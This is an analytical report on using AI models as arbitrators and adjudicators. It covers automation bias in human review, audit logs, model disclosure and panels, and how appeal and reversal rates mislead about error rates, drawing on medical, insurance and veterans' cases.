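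The closest comparison comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the group with sound advice. Because the comparison group had sound advice rather than none, the gap combines the harm from the errors with the help that the first group missed. Still, the doctors were trained professionals reading text from a language model, as the association's arbitrators are, and their training did not protect them from the errors.

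*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect among 27 radiologists who rated breast scans after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

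Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), however, found in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that people in the Netherlands did not follow an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from a human expert. A further experiment with 1,345 civil servants had the same result. An arbitrator might therefore defer to a good clerk as readily as to an AI. This makes the AI look more like an ordinary tool, but it gives no assurance that the arbitrator checks either one.

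Judges can also be influenced by the figures they see. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, asked US federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some first ruled on a meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000. They awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who had not seen the motion awarded $1,249,000. The study did not involve AI, but every draft from the AI Arbitrator concerns a sum of money, and the human arbitrator sees the AI's figure before deciding on an award.

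None of these experiments tested arbitrators on draft awards, and arbitrators might catch more errors or fewer than the people tested did. An arbitrator can look up a citation in a minute, which should make invented precedents much easier to catch than a subtle shadow on a scan. But the researchers put errors into 30% to 50% of the cases, while a good model might make them in 5%, and people tend to miss rare things. When volunteers in Wolfe and colleagues (2005) searched images for hidden tools, they missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of those that appeared in one image in a hundred.

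Familiarity with AI may make reviewers more or less careful. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Perhaps regular users had checked its work and found it good, or perhaps they used it because they already trusted it. The survey did not measure whether regular users caught its errors.

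Review can also introduce mistakes. Suppose an AI drafts the wrong outcome in a share *e* of cases, and the arbitrator corrects a share *c* of those drafts but wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct ones. The share of awards that are wrong after review is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. The table uses invented values of 60% for *c* and 2% for *f*.

| Wrong drafts | Wrong awards after review |
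|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 2.8% |

This arbitrator is worth having only if more than about 3% of drafts are wrong. As models improve, the signature contributes less to accuracy and may eventually reduce it. Supporters of human arbitrators can still defend the signature on grounds of accountability, but they must then accept that some parties will lose cases because of it.

### Logs that would expose a formality

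The Quebec arbitrator was easy to catch because the citations were fake. A better tool would have supplied real ones, and the award would probably have stood. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such glaring mistakes. An institution that keeps the right records can detect it, but the parties mostly cannot because they see only the final award.

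The simplest check is to compare each draft with the signed award. The log should separate changes of wording from changes to the reasons, the sum and the winner, because an arbitrator can polish every sentence without changing the decision. A low rate of changed outcomes may only mean that the drafts are good. The rate is more informative when the institution assigns cases at random and compares arbitrators. If arbitrators typically change the winner in 4% of drafts, one who checks just as carefully has less than a one in 3,000 chance of changing none in 200. Over 20 drafts the chance is 44%, so a small service would learn almost nothing from this comparison for years.

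Review time is useful mainly for detecting reviews that were too short. An arbitrator who signs six minutes after opening a 300-page file has not read it, and a log of which exhibits they opened would also show this. A long review time proves little, because the file may have been open while the arbitrator was doing something else. The association does not break down its promised savings of 35–45%, but if much of that comes from arbitrators spending fewer hours on each case, the institution is paying for less of the scrutiny that its certificate depends on.

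Planting errors is the most direct test. Airports project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether baggage screeners notice them. An arbitral institution could occasionally put an invented precedent, a misread clause or a plausible but wrong outcome into a draft, then reveal it as soon as the arbitrator signed and before anyone issued the award. Parties to live cases might object. Using old or invented disputes would avoid that problem, though arbitrators might be more careful if they recognised a test. The errors would have to be rare, for the reason Wolfe's experiment suggests, but the institution would still need many in total, because an arbitrator who catches 24 out of 30 could have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%.

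The institution could also withhold the AI's draft in a random tenth of cases until the arbitrator has written down a provisional outcome, a sum and brief reasons. This would restore some of the discipline of writing that the Quebec court valued. The institution could also compare these provisional sums with the ones arbitrators award when they see the draft first, which would show how much the draft influences them.

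This means certifying arbitrators on evidence of their own performance, much as the operator would certify a model, but with far fewer cases and at greater expense. Arbitrators may also object that a record of their changes exposes deliberations they have a duty to keep secret. An outside auditor could examine the individual logs in confidence, and the institution could publish only the total numbers of drafts reviewed, outcomes changed, planted errors caught and awards challenged.

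## The case for disclosing the model and letting the parties choose

In commercial arbitration, the parties spend much of their effort choosing the tribunal, because different arbitrators can reach different results on the same law and facts. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean work at Kleros, a platform on which crowdsourced jurors decide disputes. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (2026), they argue that choosing a model is the same problem in a new form, and that arbitration's existing remedies would suit it. Institutions would keep lists of approved models and record the model and version used in each case. Several models would decide together, and parties could challenge a model if its known leanings gave reason to suspect an imbalance.

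Under this approach, the parties only need to know which model will decide and how it tends to rule. Nobody has to write an answer key or make sure that a human signatory stays alert, as the alternatives require.

### Three models, 99 disputes

Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, including some about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Ast, George and Dean gave language models 99 of these cases and the same decision rules that the human jurors had received.

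| Model | Ruled for the customer | Ruled for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The two versions of Claude reached the same outcome in 88 cases. Of the 11 that changed, ten went from the customer to Lemon and one went the other way. The 89% agreement between the versions is only slightly higher than the 86% that a program always ruling for Lemon would have had with Opus 4.7. At least one version ruled for the customer in 15 cases, but both did in only four. The update also moved Claude's total most of the way to ChatGPT's, so a customer would have learned very little from a contract that named only "Claude".

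One of the changed cases concerned a charge of about $60 on a card that the customer had not used since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong initial case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so.

That is a disagreement about the burden of proof, and Lemon's rules could settle it by stating who must prove what. Some of what looks like a model's temperament may come from a gap in the rules, which the operator can close without changing the model.

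The experiment shows that the models differ, but not which of them judged best. Its only benchmark is the human jurors, whose results were closer to Opus 4.7's than to ChatGPT's. They are an odd benchmark because Kleros rewards jurors who vote with the majority and takes part of the stake of those who do not (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2026). A juror therefore gains by predicting the other jurors' votes, which may differ from the right answer.

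All the cases came from one company, and its customers' claims may be unusually weak. The article reports no repeated runs, so randomness may account for some of the changes between versions, though probably not for such a lopsided split. The authors also have an interest in the result, because they recommend randomly drawn panels of models and Kleros already uses randomly drawn panels. But they have published their data, so anyone can rerun the cases.

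### What a panel adds

Ast, George and Dean expect a panel of models to average out its members' leanings. They compare it to the courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case, because models are cheap enough for a panel to have dozens.

A majority vote of three models is more accurate than a single model if they err independently. If each model is right 90% of the time, all three are right in 72.9% of cases (0.9³) and exactly two are right in 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the three always make the same errors, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single model.

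Real models fall somewhere in between. A simple way to represent this is to assume the three models make identical decisions in some share of cases and independent decisions in the rest. That share then equals the correlation between any two models' errors.

| Correlation between errors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% |
| 0.2 | 95.8% |
| 0.4 | 94.3% |
| 0.6 | 92.9% |
| 1 | 90.0% |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. A panel of *k* models with an average correlation of *r* is worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, or about 2.2 for these nine. Adding more equally correlated models can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, or about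 2.6. Kohli estimated that human panels of about the same size were worth four to six.

Choosing models from different suppliers helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. An approved list would presumably favour accurate models, and therefore models that share more of their errors.

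Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using the models' internal activations to infer which claims they accepted. With one method of reading the activations, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with a second method it was slightly higher. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they were related.

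The most relevant test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The models answered from memory, so they might share fewer mistakes if a dispute service supplied its own rules.

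A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model because weaker models can outvote it. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and two are right 85% of the time. If all three err independently, the majority is right 96.5% of the time. If the weaker two always make the same mistakes, they decide every case, and the majority is right only 85% of the time. No vote can help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems.

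But the 15 models in the Colombian test averaged only about 75%, so the vote was much better than a model picked at random. A panel protects parties who cannot tell good models from bad ones. An operator with reliable test results would usually do better to assign the best model.

Panels are also more promising for evening out strictness than for correcting errors. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models graded the same answers and passed 63.5%, 53.6% and 41.7% of the points they checked, and a majority vote reduced the influence of the strictest and most lenient. But the middle of a panel is not necessarily neutral. If the three models in the Lemon experiment had voted together, the customer would have won between four and seven of the 99 cases, because both versions of Claude sided with the customer in four and ChatGPT's support could have added at most three more. The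 jurors apparently sided with the customer in at least nine, since their total was closer to 14 than to three. A panel with two versions of Claude is not very diverse, but a more varied one could have the same problem if most of the models on the list leaned the same way.

A panel may be most useful for deciding which cases need a human. When Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time, but when at least one dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time. An operator could escalate the split decisions, although 9% of the unanimous ones would still be wrong and would not be escalated. The models would have to vote before seeing one another's views. In a mock trial described in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated together and unanimously acquitted a teenager whom the judge in the real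 case had found guilty. The judge may have been wrong, but the models' votes were not independent because they had discussed the case first.

### When one side does the choosing

Letting the parties choose works best for two businesses that trade often and each expect to bring some claims and defend others. Both have a reason to want a balanced model and enough at stake to investigate. They should choose before a dispute arises. Afterwards, either side could run the file through every model on the list for a few dollars each and see how each would rule, which isn't possible with human arbitrators. The choice of model would then decide who wins.

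Consumers mostly do not choose the arbitration service, because the company picks it when writing its standard contract and the customer must accept the whole contract or go elsewhere. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) cites a finding that 81% of Fortune 100 companies' consumer contracts contained arbitration clauses. The Systemic Justice Project's *Clauses and Consent* cites a 2015 study in which fewer than 9% of consumers realised both that a contract had such a clause and that it would keep them out of court.

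Horton expects companies to extend these clauses to AI arbitrators to save money. Since 2019, some companies have faced thousands of individual claims at once, each with its own arbitrator's fee, and using a model would make them far cheaper to decide. According to the National Law Review, a contract that merely adopts the American Arbitration Association's rules does not opt the parties into the association's AI Arbitrator, but competing providers do not have to take the same approach.

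A company that picks the model can test several first. At the design sketch's estimate of $0.10 to $10 per decision, running 1,000 old complaints through five models would cost $500 to $50,000. If the models differed as much as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did, the company would win about 90 more cases per thousand by choosing the one that ruled for it most often. Ast, George and Dean describe this incentive but give no example of a company acting on it.

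There is good evidence that companies use similar knowledge about human arbitrators. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examined roughly 5,000 disputes between US investors and their financial advisers. In these disputes, each side receives the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and strikes out a limited number of names. Arbitrators who favoured the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen than those who favoured consumers. If both sides were equally well informed, their strikes would cancel out. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, while most customers have nothing comparable.

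An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 in the median case. Egan and colleagues fitted a model to these data and estimated that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. They attributed about 60% of that difference to firms' skill at striking names. The other 40% came from competition among arbitrators, who are paid only when selected and so try to avoid being struck by firms. This makes the whole pool friendlier to the industry, so even a well-informed customer cannot avoid the effect.

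Suppliers of AI adjudicators would face the same pressure if companies chose the models. In the fitted model, arbitrators' own sense of fairness limits how far they lean towards firms. A supplier might feel similar restraint, or worry about its reputation, but it could also offer a version tuned to require slightly more proof from customers.

Disclosure could reduce firms' advantage by making public what they now keep in private rankings. Egan and colleagues found that this advantage shrank when customers hired lawyers who specialised in arbitration, so lawyers and consumer groups could use the information on customers' behalf. But a lawyer is not worth hiring over a $60 card charge, and Egan and colleagues also estimated that giving the parties more choice would help informed consumers and hurt uninformed ones. If a service publishes its models' records but few customers can use them, letting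 the parties choose may leave the other customers worse off than assigning a model at random.

Courts may not correct this. In *What is in a Label?*, Hillman (2026) reviews work by the law professor Myriam Gilles, who observes that US courts generally enforce consumer arbitration clauses even when the clauses heavily favour the company and let it change the terms on its own. A company with that power could disclose one model when the customer signs up and switch to another later. Horton argues that the Federal Arbitration Act covers only arbitration by a "person", which would leave each state free to decide whether to enforce clauses that name an AI. A state could then require that customers have a real choice. Evans argues that reforms, including informed consent, should come before US law enforces awards made by AI alone.

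### Somebody has to keep the list

Ast, George and Dean ask who should maintain the pool of models and leave the question open. Their scheme seems to need someone in that job, because the parties cannot check for themselves that the disclosed version is the one that decided their case. Someone must also run each new version on a common set of disputes, because a new release has no record of leanings to disclose.

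Someone also has to judge challenges to a model. If a model rules for the company in 95% of cases, it may be biased, or 95% of the claims may lack merit. To tell which, whoever hears the challenge needs some independent view of how those cases should have been decided, and disclosure was supposed to remove the need for that kind of answer key. If the keeper of the list refuses to include a model that always rules for the company, it has set a pass mark, even if it calls the result a list of options rather than a certificate.

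The keeper could remove the company's advantage in choosing by drawing models at random once both sides have submitted their evidence. The parties would then be consenting to the list rather than to a particular model, which is closer to the Athenian comparison than to party choice. With a random draw, the keeper's own interests would matter a great deal. Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* reports that consumers have accused the American Arbitration Association of monopolising consumer arbitration in a proposed class action, which the association has asked a federal court to dismiss. The accusation is unproven, but any keeper that depends on companies to name it in their contracts has a reason to list models those companies like, and a random draw from that list would still favour them.

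## What appeal and reversal rates show

Appeals are the cheapest evidence an operator has of which adjudicators on its list make the most mistakes. Dissatisfied parties pick out the suspect decisions, so the operator pays reviewers to read only those.

The appeal rate, the reversal rate and their product (reversals per decision) all describe a self-selected sample. Parties often decide whether to appeal for reasons that have little to do with whether the decision was right.

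### How the worse adjudicator can look better

Suppose two adjudicators, A and B, each decide 1,000 cases, and the reviewers who hear appeals never make a mistake. A decides 50 cases wrongly. The losing parties appeal 25 of those decisions, along with 38 correct ones. B decides 100 cases wrongly, but the losing parties appeal only 10 of those, along with 36 correct ones.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
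| Wrong decisions | 50 | 100 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 25 | 10 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 38 | 36 |
| Appeal rate | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 22% |
| Reversals per decision | 2.5% | 1.0% |

B looks better than A on all three rates but makes twice as many errors. An operator using these rates to decide which to remove would remove A.

Parties appeal 4% of the correct decisions in both cases (38 of 950 and 36 of 900). The difference is that they appeal half of A's wrong decisions and only a tenth of B's. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong decisions that parties appeal, and *r* the share of correct decisions that they appeal. Then:

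- appeal rate = *ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*
- reversals per decision = *ew*

The reversal rate is reversals per decision divided by appeals per decision, so it adds no information to those two figures. The operator has two equations and three unknowns, and collecting more appeals will not help. Reviewers reversed 1.0% of B's decisions, which could mean that 10% were wrong and parties appealed a tenth of those, or that 1% were wrong and parties appealed every one. If the reviewers were perfect, B was wrong in at least 1.0% of cases, but its error rate could be much higher because any decision that nobody appealed might also be wrong.

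The rates would rank adjudicators correctly if parties appealed the same share of each adjudicator's errors. Random assignment helps, because it gives A and B similar parties and sums. But parties may appeal fewer of B's errors if B makes them mostly in small claims or against customers who don't know how to appeal. B's written reasons may also persuade the losing party that a wrong decision is right. This is a particular worry with language models, because they can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

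### Why people appeal, or don't

Whether a party appeals depends partly on the cost of appealing and the amount at stake. If an appeal costs $200 in fees and time, a party with a $150 claim would lose money by appealing even if certain to win, while a party who lost $10,000 would come out ahead on average with anything better than a 2% chance of winning. Errors in small cases therefore tend to go uncorrected, and correct decisions in large cases attract appeals.

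A party must also know that an appeal is possible and notice that something is wrong with the decision. Representation helps with both. A lawyer or a hospital's billing department already knows the deadline and the form and can use that knowledge in hundreds of cases, while someone who appeals once in a lifetime must learn them for a single case. Appeal rates can differ between groups of parties for this reason.

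US health insurance offers a real example of A and B. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, includes the 2022 results for traditional Medicare, which the government runs. Traditional Medicare required advance approval for only three categories of service. The last column below is the product of the other two.

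| Service | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment, prosthetics and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

The equipment denials were by far the worst of the three by reversal rate but the best by reversals per denial. The appeal figures fit two explanations. Perhaps equipment suppliers appealed only their strongest cases, while ambulance companies, which depend on repeat trips, also appealed doubtful ones. Or a great many wrong equipment denials may have gone unchallenged.

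### Medicare Advantage

Most of the available data concern Medicare Advantage, the private plans that compete with traditional Medicare. In 2024, these insurers ruled on 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

They therefore reversed 9.3% of their denials, or 0.7% of all their decisions. The 0.7% figure is especially flattering because it counts approvals, which patients have no reason to appeal. Appeals therefore don't catch approvals that an insurer should have refused, and an adjudicator that approved everything would never be reversed. This problem is smaller in disputes between two parties, because either decision leaves a loser who might appeal, but one side may still be much more willing to appeal than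 the other.

An appeal can succeed even when the adjudicator was right to refuse the original request. KFF notes that the request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. The operator can separate these cases from mistakes by recording whether the reviewer saw new evidence. If many reversals depend on new evidence, the adjudicator may still be at fault for failing to ask for it.

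Reviewers' incentives also affect reversal rates. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Private plans under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, have no automatic independent medical review, and neither do individual plans sold on the federal Affordable Care Act Marketplace. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 reversal rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for Medicaid plans and 43% for Marketplace plans. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that automatic outside review may make Medicare Advantage insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. If so, a higher reversal rate partly reflects better reviewing.

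The fall in the reversal rate from 80.7% to 67% does not show that Medicare Advantage denials improved. The 2025 figure covers six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by the insurers' enrolment rather than by their number of appeals. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reported a reversal rate of 0% might have won every appeal or received none. In July 2026, federal regulators updated their reporting template to say they expect the underlying counts, and a proposed rule would require them.

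Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's denials and 19.9% of CVS's. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may be less inclined to appeal its decisions, or may settle disagreements before making a formal request. Centene overturned 95.5% of the denials appealed to it, while Kaiser overturned 51.0%. None of these figures separates denials by software from denials by people. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many decisions they made with the help of technology such as AI.

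### The 90% error rate of nH Predict

The best-known accuracy figure for an AI system in health insurance, the 90% error rate attributed to nH Predict, is actually a reversal rate. The system, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, predicts how much further care a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing the patient with a database of six million others. Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the model to override doctors while knowing that it had "a 90% error rate".

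The plaintiffs base that number on their belief that internal appeals and administrative law judges reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients challenged. They plead this "upon information and belief", which means they have not yet proved it. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, made the same point about the figure's origin after social media posts revived it in September 2026.

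The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. They took that number from a study of Marketplace plans in 2021, not Medicare Advantage, where the appeal rate has been far higher. Even if both numbers were right for nH Predict, reviewers would have overturned 0.18% of all denials, and the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The complaint is more useful on why patients might not appeal. According to the plaintiffs, many were too ill to appeal or knew too little about the process, and could not afford to keep paying for care during an appeal. They say employees refused to show patients the nH Predict report because it was proprietary. They also allege that when a patient won, the insurer immediately asked for new medical records so it could start the process again. If that is true, even a successful appeal might get the patient only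 a little more care.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) on disclosure, issued in March, left that dispute for later. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether the company meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not the source code or the data behind it. The court also cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how many denials were wrong.

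The trial may not show how accurate the model is either. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. They depend largely on whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as the plan documents promised. That promise could have been broken even if the model was perfectly accurate, and it might have been kept if the model was inaccurate but physicians properly overruled it.

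The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. They must separately report how often they reversed a decision after a user complained. This separation is sensible because someone whose post is removed may write another instead of complaining, so complaints probably miss many mistakes. A platform that estimated its error rate by dividing successful complaints by removals would only be reporting reversals per decision again.

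### An agency that graded itself

An operator can avoid the selection problem by checking decisions itself, but the US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how such checks can mislead. The Board hears appeals from veterans denied disability payments or other benefits. Its own lawyers review a random sample of draft decisions, and the Board publishes the share without errors as its accuracy rate.

*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, gives the Board of Veterans' Appeals an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018, even though the Board had raised its output by 62% in a year. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the audit office of Congress, gives a rate of 91.9% for cases under the Board's newer procedure in fiscal year 2022, when reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts. Yet from 2019 to 2022, the court above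 the Board sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

Both figures can be accurate. Veterans and their lawyers presumably appeal the decisions that look weakest, so the court sees a worse selection than the Board's reviewers do. The court and the reviewers also apply different standards. The reviewers count only what the Board calls "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back concern inadequate explanations, and whether an explanation is adequate is easier to debate. The court's figure is not an error rate either, because the court rarely reverses the Board outright, and in many cases the two sides agree to send the case back without any judge examining the file.

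In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues tested whether the review improved decisions. The Board chose drafts at random, so reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally strong beforehand. When reviewers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. If they were catching the errors that mattered to the court, the reviewed cases should have survived appeals more often, but across more than 500,000 cases they did no better than the unreviewed ones.

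A companion study by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used nearly 600,000 cases and found that the Board's quality review programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Based on internal records, they explain that the Board had an accuracy target, and a stricter review would have found more errors and lowered its score. Ames and colleagues concluded that the programme served to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy. They knew the programme unusually well because David Ames had run the Board's quality review office.

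Careful review may still be useful despite the lack of an effect. A review that finds errors in only 6% of drafts can improve at most 6% of them. Judges were also free to ignore the reviewers, and Curda found that the Board did not track whether the judges made the corrections. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years the auditors examined, so nobody could verify those accuracy rates.

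### Random audits

Auditing a random sample of cases corrects for self-selection in appeals. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, warns in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) against judging quality by appeals alone, because appealed cases may not be representative. It also recommends that reviewers be free from pressure by the people whose work they check. An operator that advertises its pool's accuracy has a conflict of interest similar to the Board's, so it should probably let someone else choose the reviewers and define what counts as an error.

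The audit works best if reviewers receive the file as the adjudicator saw it, without the decision, the adjudicator's name or any sign of an appeal. They write down their own outcome, and the operator then compares it with the adjudicator's. Files should go to reviewers at random, because reviewers differ in strictness. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, observe that at the US Social Security Administration, the rate at which reviewers send decisions back partly reflects variation among the reviewers. If one adjudicator's files all went to the strictest reviewer, that adjudicator would look worse than it was.

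With perfect reviewers, an audit of 100 decisions from each adjudicator would find about five errors by A and ten by B. Because of chance, it would rank B as worse only about nine times in ten. That is still far better than the appeal data, which strongly but wrongly suggest that A is worse. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the operator would need to audit about 430 decisions from each.

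Random samples contain many easy cases, so reviewers spend much of their time confirming decisions that nobody would question. ACUS suggests that agencies also consider oversampling the kinds of cases where they expect problems. The operator must then weight the results by each group's share of the pool. Suppose 10% of a pool's decisions involve unclear contracts, and reviewers examine 1,000 of those and 1,000 others. They find errors in 20% of the first group and 2% of the second. The raw error rate is 11%, but the correct estimate for the pool is 3.8% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%). Cases that reviewers pick because they look suspicious are useful for finding faults, but the operator must exclude them from this calculation.

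### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Real reviewers miss some errors and object to some sound decisions. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for the same problem in medicine, where a screening test misses some sick people and raises false alarms about healthy ones. If reviewers catch a share *s* of wrong decisions and clear a share *c* of sound ones, the share they flag is

*p* = *es* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)

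Solving for the true error rate gives

*e* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose reviewers flag 8% of decisions, catch 80% of errors and clear 97% of sound decisions. The estimated error rate is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.77, or 6.5%. In 1,000 decisions, that means about 65 errors, of which reviewers flag 52. They also flag 28 of the 935 sound decisions, for a total of 80. Roughly a third of the flags are false alarms, so the operator should not treat each one as a proven mistake.

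With these reviewers, the raw figure is too high when the true error rate is below 13% and too low when it is above. It also makes adjudicators look more alike than they are. The reviewers would flag about 6.9% of A's decisions and 10.7% of B's, although B makes twice as many errors. The correction recovers the true error rates of 5% and 10%.

The corrected estimate is still imprecise when the sample is small. If the 8% came from eight flags in 100 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to about 13%. With 320 flags in 4,000 decisions, the margin of error shrinks to about one percentage point either way, if the operator knows *s* and *c* exactly.

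The operator usually doesn't know its reviewers' error rates, so it has to estimate them by giving reviewers decisions whose correctness it already knows, such as old cases on which several experts agreed, with errors added to some. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. By its method, if the operator tested its reviewers on 100 wrong decisions and 100 sound ones, the margin on the 6.5% would be roughly four points, even with 4,000 audited decisions. Nearly all of that comes from not knowing the false alarm rate precisely, because sound decisions are much more common than wrong ones. Testing reviewers on 400 sound decisions instead of 100 would cut the margin to about 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues recommend a small trial first to find the best split between wrong and sound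 decisions.

The wrong decisions planted in this test need to be about as hard to spot as real ones, but they do not have to make up the same share of cases. If the operator plants obvious mistakes, it will overestimate how many real ones its reviewers catch, and so underestimate the adjudicator's error rate.

### Reviewers who defer, and reviewers that are models

Blind review guards against deference, which can distort the estimated error rate. Suppose the same reviewers see the adjudicator's decision first and simply accept it half the time. They would flag 4% of decisions instead of 8%. An operator that still assumed they caught 80% of errors and cleared 97% of sound decisions would calculate an error rate of 1.3%, although the true rate was still 6.5%. The experiments on doctors and radiologists described earlier suggest that such deference is a realistic risk. The operator needs to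 measure its reviewers' accuracy under the conditions in which they work.

Some review rules require deference. The Board's lawyers had to leave debatable rulings alone, much as courts do with arbitral awards. Such rules may be good for finality or independence, but they lower the reversal rate without making any decision more accurate. The reversal rates of two services are comparable only if their reviewers apply the same standard.

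AI reviewers are much cheaper than people and could check all 40,000 of the pool's decisions every year. Social Security already uses software that checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem, according to Glaze and colleagues. But the operator would still need human judgment to learn how often the AI reviewer is wrong. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 human-checked answers to narrow the range of plausible results to ten percentage points, however many other answers the AI reviewer graded.

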